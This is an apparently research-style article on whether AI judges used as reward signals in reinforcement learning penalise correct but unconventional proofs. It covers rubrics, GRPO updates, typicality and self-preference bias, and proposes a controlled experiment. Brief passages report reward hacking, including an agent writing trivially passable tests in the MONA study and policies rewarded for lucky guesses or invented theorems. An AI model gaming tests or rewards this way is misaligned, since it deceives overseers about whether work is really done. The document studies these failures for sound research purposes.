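# Do AI judges favour conventional derivations, and does that narrow how models reason?

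## How a judge's score becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers later train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score has usually come from a simple program that compares the final answer with a known one. Increasingly, it comes from a second language model, the judge, which reads the whole solution and grades it.

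Judges are attractive because they can score a solution's method, which comparing answers cannot do. But if they give higher marks to a textbook solution than to a correct but less common one, models trained on those marks may end up with fewer ways to solve a problem.

### Scoring answers and scoring reasoning

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over the solutions it might write for any problem. A rollout is one complete attempt drawn from that distribution. Each rollout receives a number, called the reward, and training aims to maximise the policy's average reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards given once, at the end of a solution, from those given after each reasoning step. A single reward for a whole solution gives the training algorithm little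 information about which steps raised or lowered it. A judge's grade for a whole proof usually has the same drawback, even though the judge has read every line.

An answer-checked reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. Training of this kind is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In programming, the equivalent check is a set of tests that the code must pass. Checking an answer takes little compute, and the reward does not depend on the method, so a short proof, a page of brute-force calculation and a lucky guess all score 1 if they end in the right number.

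Developers want more than a final-answer check, in part because a lucky guess can pass one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach a right answer through flawed logic, and that a theorem to prove may have no final number to check. It reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept faulty proofs as correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) names medicine and science as fields whose open-ended questions have no automatic check.

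There is also a safety argument for grading the method, and it predates most current work on judges. The research organisation Ought (2022) described two ways to train a system to advise on business decisions. Developers could optimise it for decisions that later produce good returns, or have it imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a well-equipped human supervisor. Ought argued for supervising the process, partly because many tasks, such as long-range forecasting, offer no outcome to train on, and partly because a system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported an experiment in which reward models trained on feedback for each step picked out correct solutions more reliably than those trained on final results. OpenAI cited a further benefit, that step-by-step feedback trains a model towards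 reasoning "endorsed by humans".

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea furthest. Its agent receives the immediate reward for a step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be, and later outcomes add nothing. In one test, the agent wrote both a program and the tests for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and the approval-based method did not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent confined to strategies its overseer understands will miss some very good ones that the overseer cannot understand. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. Missing good strategies is easiest to defend when the overseer withholds approval only from what it cannot follow, and much harder to defend if it also marks down methods that it can follow but seldom sees.

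### What the judge grades against

Most judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and some also see a reference solution, a correct solution supplied for comparison. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward. For each of m criteria the judge decides whether the response meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and each criterion has a weight w:

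reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

An answer-checked reward is the special case where the rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches. In a looser variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall in their medical and scientific training runs.

Experts rarely write such rubrics by hand, since training needs thousands of them. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI models a reference answer for each question and had them write 7 to 20 criteria. On held-out questions from HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, the policy trained with these rubrics scored 35.9%, against 32.0% when the rubric-writing model had no reference answer. So developers have a good reason to derive rubrics from references, and in mathematics a reference solution takes one particular route.

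In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn reference solutions to competition problems into marking schemes on the seven-point olympiad scale. They told human graders to treat each scheme as a description of the expected approach, not a rigid checklist, and to credit valid alternatives. For the automatic judges, they compared a flexible instruction, which lets the judge match another method to equivalent checkpoints, with a strict one, which tells the judge to penalise any deviation from the scheme. OpenAI's o3 gave scores closer to the experts' under the flexible instruction, with an average error of 0.96 points against 1.10 under the strict one. The strict instruction worked better for two less accurate judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

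Training favours small, fast judges. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs. Each batch had 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the judge had to grade 1,024 proofs per batch. They chose the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B as judge and tested five grading prompts on human-graded proofs. The strict prompt agreed most closely with the human grades. They write that it "rejects solutions that deviate" from the rubric, but the prompt's text is less clear-cut. Under it, the judge must still map a different but valid method onto equivalent checkpoints, but must also automatically penalise the omission of a rubric step. The milder version of the prompt forbids that automatic penalty.

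Other designs vary just as much. The rubric-writing prompt in *RefGrader* (2025) calls for "method-independent language throughout". A grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution". In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the MathArena evaluation platform, the rubric-writing prompt allows an alternative route only where the official solution gives one. Shao and colleagues use no reference solutions. Their judge gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small gaps and 0 for a fatally flawed one. A judge-based reward therefore does not have to include a preferred method, though many rubrics do.

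### Three proofs and one rubric

A small example shows how a rubric can penalise a correct proof. The claim to be proved is that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on).

The textbook proof is by induction. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². Suppose the claim holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So the claim also holds for n + 1, and therefore for every positive integer n.

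A telescoping proof starts from the identity k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1, which expresses the k-th odd number as a difference of neighbouring squares. The sum of the first n odd numbers is then (1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (n² − (n − 1)²). Every square except n² cancels or is zero, so the sum is n².

The third proof is a picture that starts with a single cell. Growing a square of side k − 1 into a square of side k takes one new cell at the end of each row, one at the end of each column and one in the corner, which makes 2k − 1 cells. Each odd number is therefore an L-shaped layer, and the first n layers fill a square of n² cells. A drawing shows only one value of n, so a careful grader would also want the sentence about growing the square.

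These proofs differ in strategy, meaning the main idea of a solution apart from its wording and layout. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, illustrate the same distinction with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula share a strategy even if one skips a few steps, while a solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different one. The boundary is not always this clear. The picture is close to a drawing of the telescoping identity, and a logician could say that the cancellation relies on an unstated induction. Any count of strategies therefore depends on how finely they are divided.

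Suppose now that a model has written the following rubric with only the induction proof in front of it.

| Checkpoint | Points | Counterpart in the telescoping proof |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the case n = 1 | 1 | No separate check; the sum simply starts from 0² |
| States the assumption for n | 1 | None needed; cancellation does this work |
| Adds the next odd number, 2n + 1 | 2 | Writes every odd number as a difference of squares |
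| Shows that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² | 2 | The same identity, with k = n + 1 |
| Concludes that the claim holds for all n | 1 | The sum collapses to n² for any n |

The telescoping proof is correct and complete, but its score depends on how the judge applies the rubric. A judge that scores according to the purpose of each checkpoint will give it all seven points. A judge that accepts the algebra and the conclusion, but deducts points for the missing base case and the missing assumption, will give it five. A judge that applies the rubric literally might give it two, for the shared identity.

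The rubric above is made up, but real ones can be just as narrow. Qu and colleagues print a sample scheme for a problem about counting pairs of grid paths that never meet. Five of its seven points assume that the solver either swaps the tails of two paths where they first cross or uses a named lemma that does the same job. A solver who counted the pairs correctly by some other means would depend on the judge to accept their steps as equivalent. Another scheme in the same set, for a geometry problem, is less narrow and gives a separate chain of checkpoints for each of two approaches.

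### One step of GRPO

A low mark affects the policy only through the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes and which Qu and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues both use. One step goes as follows. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem. The judge, or the answer check, gives each solution i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the solution's advantage:

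Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

It then adjusts the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and solutions with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight correct proofs of the odd-number claim, six by induction and two by telescoping, and the judge gives each induction proof 7 and each telescoping proof 5. The mean score is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each induction proof therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each telescoping proof about −1.73, so the update makes the policy less likely to use telescoping. GRPO compares a solution only with the others in its group, so it penalises a correct proof with a below-average score just as it would a wrong one.

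If the reward had depended only on correctness, all eight proofs would have scored 1. Every advantage would then have been zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the step would not have changed the policy. If some of the eight had been wrong, each correct proof would have received the same positive advantage, whatever its method.

Many versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, which is an earlier version of the same model. It is unrelated to a reference solution. The penalty can partly preserve a strategy that the judge disfavours. *DeepSeekMath* gives it a weight of 0.04, while Qu and colleagues leave it out.

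Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, to see what training has done. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows how to estimate it without bias from a larger sample.

### The claim in four premises

The worry about judges is really a chain of four claims:

1. Of two correct and complete solutions, judges tend to give the higher score to the conventional derivation, the one whose strategy is most common in textbooks, reference solutions or training text.
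2. Training on such scores amplifies the preference, so that a modest difference in marks becomes a large difference in how often the policy uses each strategy.
3. The policy's range of strategies shrinks as a result.
4. Something of value goes with the lost strategies, for instance the ability to solve a problem on which the usual approach fails.

Each can fail while the others hold. The judge may translate the rubric correctly and give the telescoping proof its seven points. Or it may deduct points so inconsistently from one reading to the next that the scores don't steadily discourage telescoping. Steady discouragement may make telescoping rarer without eliminating it, and a policy that only ever used induction on such problems has no variety to lose. Even a policy that has stopped using telescoping may be no worse off, if induction solves every problem it will be given.

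The premises also need different kinds of evidence. A judge might give unusual proofs low marks because its rubric is narrow or because it has a typicality bias, meaning a preference for familiar text in itself, and an experiment on judges has to distinguish the two. Evidence for the third premise is the easiest to misread, because a policy can also lose strategies when its reward comes from checking answers. Approaches that are already common appear in more rollouts and so receive more of the reinforcement. Narrowing after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge caused it.

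## What a preference for conventional derivations is

A judge prefers conventional derivations if it tends to give a higher score to the solution with the more common strategy when two solutions are equally correct, complete and clear. Judges are noisy, so if the induction proof of the odd-numbers claim gets 7 points and the telescoping proof gets 5, the gap may be due to chance. A preference is a gap that remains after averaging over many readings, many problems and several write-ups of each strategy.

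Which strategy is more common also depends on the context. Telescoping, for example, is routine in a course on series but rare in a first course on proofs. Researchers can conveniently measure how common each strategy is by sampling a model many times before any reinforcement learning and counting how often it uses each one, since these frequencies roughly reflect the text the model learned from.

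### Typicality as a term in the reward

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, wrote down a formula for a rater who favours familiar text:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response to it, and r is the score the rater gives. r_true is the score the response deserves for doing the task well. The reference model π_ref is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that it would write exactly this response. The logarithm of that probability measures how typical the response is, and the weight α sets how much typicality counts. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses scores higher. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to the same prompt.

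To see whether α is positive in practice, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of model responses that human raters marked separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness marks, and looked at which response in each pair had the higher helpfulness mark. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference between their rewards. If r_true is the same for both responses, that difference is α times the difference between their log-likelihoods.

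The fit gave α = 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning. A fit to all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave slightly smaller values of 0.46 and 0.49. So typicality predicted which response the raters found more helpful. But one of two equally correct responses can also be more helpful because it is clearer, and clear writing may be easier to predict.

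This result does not establish that AI judges prefer conventional derivations, because the raters were human and the texts did not focus on derivations. Zhang and colleagues also ran a cruder check that included machine ratings. Using 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets, they counted how often the preferred response was also more probable under five smaller base models. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, the preferred response was more probable 57.5% to 60.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. But they could not match these pairs on correctness, so some of the excess may arise because better answers are more predictable.

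A further problem, and for derivations probably the biggest, is that the formula measures the familiarity of wording. The probability of a particular proof y is the probability of its strategy s multiplied by the probability of that exact text given the strategy:

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(s | x) × π_ref(y | s, x)

Suppose a base model proves the odd-numbers claim by induction 75% of the time and by telescoping 25% of the time. Induction then has a log-probability advantage of log 3, or about 1.1, however long the proof is. Wording can easily have a larger effect. In a proof of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), phrasing that lowers the average log-probability by 0.05 per token lowers the total by 10.

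The HelpSteer fit used the average per token, which reduces the advantage of the commoner strategy to 1.1/200, or 0.0055. With α = 0.57, that would improve induction's odds of winning by about 0.3%. So even a judge with exactly the same bias as the HelpSteer raters would hardly penalise telescoping for being the rarer choice. Any larger penalty would have to come from unfamiliar wording that the strategy brings with it, or from a separate bias about methods. Giving the two parts their own weights makes the difference explicit:

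r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α_s log π_ref(s | x) + α_w log π_ref(y | s, x) + ε(x)

A preference for conventional derivations is a positive α_s. Zhang and colleagues estimated a single weight, α, for strategy and wording together, and it probably reflects mostly wording. They show that training on a reward with a positive α concentrates a policy on its most likely outputs, but the effect on strategies would depend on α_s.

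### Other reasons for a low mark

A judge can mark down the telescoping proof for at least five other reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | What happens to the two proofs | A comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge favours the induction proof because it wrote that proof itself | An induction proof by an unrelated model gets no such advantage |
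| Liking for fluent text | The telescoping proof loses marks for stiff or unfamiliar phrasing | The same argument in stock textbook phrases gets them back |
| Matching against a reference | The rubric has a point for the base case, and telescoping has no base case | Under a rubric written from the telescoping proof, induction loses marks instead |
| Stricter demands for justification | The judge asks for a proof that the squares cancel, but accepts "by induction" without comment | Spelling out the cancellation restores the marks |
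| Failure to follow the argument | The judge loses track and settles on a middling score | A telescoping proof with a false identity gets much the same score |

Stricter demands are the hardest to separate from the preference itself. If both proofs leave an equally easy step to the reader and the judge takes a point off only the telescoping one, the judge is applying a double standard, which counts as a preference under the definition. But sometimes the unusual proof does leave more out. For example, a solver could verify the claim for n = 0, 1 and 2 and add that both sides are quadratic in n, so they must agree everywhere. The idea is valid, but a judge is right to ask why the sum is quadratic.

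Judges can also be too strict about conventional arguments. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human specialists on university-level proofs. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the specialists did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to unstated steps in standard contour integrals, which specialists accept as common knowledge. Contour integration is the textbook method there, so the lower scores can't be a penalty for rare strategies.

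Instructions to AI judges often tell them to compare a solution with a reference. One prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* gives an incomplete solution its single point for partial progress only if the grading guidelines explicitly mention that progress. A solver who found the difference-of-squares identity but never summed it could get nothing under guidelines written for induction. The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues tested puts mathematical validity first and the reference solution last, as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity". *RefGrader* has its judge check whether the steps that follow an alternative main step remain logically valid. The instructions alone could therefore lead a judge to favour induction under some of these prompts and not others.

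When a grader fails to follow an argument, its low score can look like bias against the method. Ma and colleagues describe a solution that used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled one point. Their automatic grader then treated all the later claims about angles and collinear points as unjustified. In another case, a model made false claims about divisors, then started again and produced a valid proof, but the grader still penalised the abandoned attempt heavily. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the grader was biased against coordinate methods or exploration.

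Random error can also lower the scores of unusual proofs. A correct and complete proof deserves 7 out of 7, so any grading mistake can only lower its score. If a judge finds telescoping harder to follow than induction and therefore makes more mistakes grading it, correct telescoping proofs will score lower on average, even though the judge has no preference for induction.

### Perplexity and self-preference

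Most experiments on familiarity in judges are about self-preference, and many of them use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so it is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the text's tokens.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) is a major source of the idea that perplexity explains self-preference. In the study, eight models, all now old, judged pairs of chatbot responses on which people had already voted. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The paper measures GPT-4's self-preference as the difference, 0.520.

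Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six open models they examined favoured the less surprising response more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. They concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text, since a model's own output is usually unsurprising to it. However, they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so their test of this explanation left out the model with the strongest self-preference. They also suggested that high-perplexity text may come from areas the judge doesn't fully understand, in which case some of the apparent preference for familiar text would be a failure to understand the alternative.

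Studies from 2026 find that perplexity explains only part of judges' biases. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied judges that favour answers in English over answers in other languages. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase both answers in the judge's own style, then measured perplexity only on the tokens that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for many languages, preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge still leaned towards English over Chinese. The researchers warn that noise in their perplexity measure may exaggerate the separate effect of language. Still, the result makes a positive α_s more plausible, since it suggests that a judge can favour a whole category of text more than its predictability explains.

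*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on rubrics whose criteria a program could check. It measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that its own output had failed, and divided this by the same rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's reached 20.

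Pombal and colleagues could also compare outputs of similar perplexity for nine judges with open weights. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench. Self-recognition mattered more, with a LiveCodeBench ratio of 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The bias evidently persists under clear criteria and isn't fully explained by familiar wording.

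Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference arises because judges make mistakes on questions they find hard. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often the judge voted for it over a better one. They then replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and measured again. If the judge votes for the substitute nearly as often, authorship can't be the reason. Across 16 models and 9 datasets, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had reported. An apparent penalty for rare strategies could also come from question difficulty, so it needs a similar control.

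*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test that separates models' choices from their wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then judged all the selections. Because the wording was fixed, the models differed only in what they chose. Their choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

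Even so, Chae and colleagues found that the judges showed no overall preference for their own kind of selection. This result controls for quality and severity, and it excludes two judges that barely told the selections apart, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. On originality, the judges rated their own selections slightly lower. This counts against the idea that a judge naturally rewards the choices it would make itself. But choosing story elements differs from choosing a proof strategy, because training text contains standard solutions for proofs and the judge has to verify each step.

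The same study found that calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its marks by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, but revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias. The two studies used different tasks and labels, so they don't settle how much authorship matters. An experiment on strategies can avoid the issue by using unlabelled solutions that the judge didn't write.

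### When a lower mark is fair

A lower mark for an unusual solution is fair if the reason for it is a defect that would lower a conventional solution's mark just as much, or a restriction stated in the problem. The judge is at fault if it would have given the same strategy a higher mark had it been more common. This test is hard to apply in some cases.

Moessner's theorem, an obscure result, describes how to produce powers by deleting numbers from the sequence 1, 2, 3, … and taking running totals. In its first case, deleting every second number leaves the odd numbers, whose running totals are 1, 4, 9 and so on. A solver could therefore cite the theorem as a one-line proof that the first n odd numbers sum to n². A judge can fairly refuse full marks because this case of the theorem is the claim to be proved, and the same objection would apply if the theorem were famous.

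Another solver might cite the formula for an arithmetic series, n(first + last)/2, which gives n(1 + 2n − 1)/2 = n². If a judge accepts this, it should also accept a less famous result of similar strength, provided the solver states it correctly and checks its conditions.

A judge may be unable to tell an obscure theorem from an invented one. If it accepts both, training will reward the policy for inventing theorems. Rejecting both seems better for a judge that can't look anything up, but it penalises some valid solutions for their obscurity. Giving the judge access to a library of theorems, or requiring the solver to prove any result outside a stated list, would avoid most of these penalties.

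Some correct proofs take a lot of work to check. A geometry problem may have a short argument with similar triangles and also a solution that takes four pages of coordinate algebra. Training favours judges that use little compute, and these may not check all four pages. If the score is meant as a probability that the proof is right, a lower score for the long calculation can be reasonable, since it contains more places for an error. If the score is meant as a mark for the proof itself, and the proof is correct, the lower score is a mistake. The policy gets the same low reward either way. More computation or a formal proof checker could fix the mistake, but telling the judge to be open-minded about methods probably would not.

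A course may also permit only certain methods. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two rubrics for each of their 272 problems. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets a solver skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric calls for work from the definitions taught in the course, and the accompanying prompt instructs the judge to penalise "advanced machinery used without derivation". A short proof by the residue theorem, a powerful result in complex analysis, could earn full marks under the first and lose some under the second. Both verdicts would be fair, because the first rubric tests whether the claim has been proved and the second tests whether the student can prove it with the permitted tools. Similarly, telescoping deserves a low mark if the exercise says "prove by induction". But the judge shouldn't penalise the policy for breaking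 a restriction that appears only in the rubric, because the policy never saw it.

Changing the rubric had little effect. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge's own standard of correctness largely overrides such instructions.

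The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The human specialists graded only under the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have moved away from their scores wherever a solution used methods the course rubric forbids. The small change could mean that the judge ignored the restriction, or that few solutions violated it. Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that their human scores may exclude valid non-standard proofs, which makes the scores an uncertain standard for detecting this bias.

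### An experiment with matched pairs

None of these studies isolates a preference for conventional strategies. An experiment that did would use problems with at least two established strategies and sample a base model a few hundred times to estimate how common each strategy is. It should include problems where telescoping is the standard method and induction is rare. Otherwise, a judge that simply favours induction would appear to favour convention.

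For each problem, the researchers would write several solutions per strategy and have experts or a formal proof checker confirm that all are correct. The steps left to the reader should be equally easy in every solution, and the solutions should look alike on the page. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as features that can sway reward models (models trained to output a score). In *One Bias After Another* (2026), adding an expression of doubt to a correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Beginning one solution with "this may not be the usual way, but" would therefore make the comparison unfair.

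Perplexity is harder to match, because a rare strategy is by definition less predictable where the solver chooses it. The researchers could state the strategy in the prompt and measure the perplexity of the remaining text, which corresponds to π_ref(y | s, x) in the formula above. They could also write each strategy in stock and unfamiliar phrasing. If only wording affects the judge's scores, induction and telescoping will score alike within each style.

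The judge should see one solution at a time, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference much stronger in side-by-side comparisons. The solutions should carry no author labels, and they could come from people or from models outside the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, treats the judge's origin as an experimental factor in a fully crossed design. An experiment on conventional derivations could likewise cross several families of judges with several families of writers.

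To separate the preference from reference matching, the judge would score each solution twice, once with a rubric based on the common strategy and once with a rubric based on the rare one. Suppose induction, the common strategy, beats telescoping by 2 points under the induction rubric and loses by 1 point under the telescoping rubric. Let P be the judge's preference for induction and M the advantage of matching the rubric, and assume M is the same for both strategies. Then P + M = 2 and P − M = −1, so P = 0.5 and M = 1.5. Matching the rubric would account for 1.5 points of induction's 2-point lead, and the judge's preference would account for the other 0.5.

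A third run with no reference would be a useful check, but a judge without a reference may be more easily misled by fluent writing. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements with human graders in a setting without references, and 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

Each solution also needs a second version containing one serious error, which should be equally easy to spot in either strategy. If the judge catches errors in telescoping proofs as reliably as in induction proofs, but still gives correct telescoping proofs lower marks, it is unlikely that the lower marks come from a failure to follow the proofs. If it misses more errors in telescoping proofs, poor understanding probably explains at least part of the gap in marks.

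The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a judge's scores for comparable solutions have a standard deviation of 1 point, the researchers would need about 400 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level. With enough problems, they could also check whether the gap grows with the difference in log-frequency between the two strategies. The slope would be a direct estimate of α_s, in points of score.

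## Do judges under-score valid unusual solutions?

None of the studies relevant to the first premise included the matched-pair experiment. Most measured how closely AI judges agree with human graders, so a preference for conventional derivations would have to show up in the disagreements. Those disagreements show that judges sometimes give low marks to correct solutions that are terse or untidy, and that rubrics written from one solution tend to favour that solution's method when grading unfinished work. There is little sign that a good judge marks down a complete proof for its strategy alone, but the studies included few proofs that could have tested this.

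### Student answers and model answers

Students' exam answers are a natural place to look for unfamiliar reasoning. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 of them from high-school tests, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as sequences and trigonometric functions. For comparison, they had small language models play the role of a student and write another 224 solutions to the same problems. Human experts graded both sets. Four AI judges then graded them too, given a reference solution and marking scheme.

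| Judge | Mean squared error on student answers | Mean squared error on model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 |

All four judges were less accurate on the students' answers than on the model answers, though the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro had a squared error of 2.96 on the students' answers, so it was typically off by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 points on the model answers. A second human grader, who marked 50 of the student answers, had a squared error of only 0.18, so vague marking schemes can't explain much of the judges' error.

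Mao and colleagues connect the gap to predictability. They split the answers into steps and showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, everything up to the end of one step. From the model's predictions for the next token, they recorded the highest probability given to any token that appeared in the following step. This averaged 0.11 for the students' answers and 0.33 for the models' answers. Two other small models gave similar results.

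This result shows that students make less predictable mistakes than small language models do. It does not establish typicality bias, because the measurement covers only passages where an answer had lost points (278 from students and 328 from models), so a correct telescoping argument would not have been counted. Mao and colleagues also compare the two groups only as wholes, and do not report whether the judges graded the least predictable student answers worst.

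Some of the unpredictability may come from processing, because software read the students' handwriting and language models then corrected the text and translated it into English. When a model rewrote the student answers in textbook style, the steps became even less predictable, with the average falling from 0.11 to 0.06. The rewriting did not help Gemini grade much better either. Of 72 answers it had misgraded by at least two points, it still misgraded 64 by that much. Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its errors.

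Squared error also does not show whether a judge scored a solution too high or too low. Scoring a valid unusual solution two points too low produces the same squared error as scoring a wrong solution two points too high.

The researchers looked for the cause of disagreement in the 64 student answers that Gemini and the experts scored two or more points apart. A language model proposed a cause for each, and human experts corrected the labels. The final labels attributed 26 disagreements to error severity (how many points to deduct for a mistake), 20 to logical rigour and 18 to process norms, such as skipped steps. None fell into the fourth category, insight recognition, which was for valid alternative methods that the rubric does not reflect.

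The category wording makes that zero slightly less reassuring. The appendix defines insight recognition neutrally, but the labelling prompt describes it mainly as a human grader missing a valid method that the judge credits. The reverse case, which matters here, appears only in brackets at the end. The prompt defines the other three categories as cases where the judge is more generous than the human grader.

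The four cases printed in the paper are all of that kind. In one, a student working on a sequence problem assumed that the sequence was geometric, wrote a few lines of algebra and left the second part blank. The expert gave 1 point out of 14. Gemini gave 7 and praised the fragment as a "valid alternative method".

Even at face value, finding none out of 64 is compatible with a true share of almost 5%. The count also leaves out smaller disagreements. On another third of the student answers, Gemini's mark differed from the experts' by at least one point but less than two, and those differences could include a consistent one-point penalty for unusual methods. The paper also doesn't report how many students used an unusual method. In an exam, most students probably used whatever method their teacher had shown them.

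### Correct solutions that lose marks

Ma and colleagues assembled ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that stronger models wrote for 145 competition problems, with expert marks out of 7. Their best grader, ProofGrader, has o3 mark each proof five times and takes the median. Its mark was more than one point below the experts' for 12.2% of the proofs and more than one point above for 10.8%.

The researchers then read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five readings missed the expert mark by two points or more. The false start and the mislabelled point described earlier come from this review. In another pattern, one flaw could both stop a proof from earning several checkpoints and trigger a general deduction, so a proof with real progress ended up with zero. ProofGrader also required justification for trivial steps. None of these patterns penalises a rare method as such, although a judge that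 doesn't recognise a method may well require more small justifications.

Some unfamiliar arguments got too much credit. For a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an elaborate proof using a height function but never checked that certain paths do not cross, which the argument requires. ProofGrader still gave the proof credit for its overall structure. If unfamiliar methods were enough to lower a score, this proof should have scored lower.

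ProofBench is a poor source of valid unusual proofs, however. Even the strongest of the three proof-writing models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. The models' instructions allowed only well-known theorems, and said that a proof would score zero if it cited research-paper results not taught in early undergraduate courses. The data therefore probably contains few obscure but correct citations, which are one of the more interesting cases.

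The expert marks are also an imperfect standard. The experts used an AI-written marking scheme and could consult an AI-generated judgment of each proof. If that judgment was unfair to an unusual proof, the expert's mark may be partly unfair in the same way, and comparing the judge with the expert would not detect this.

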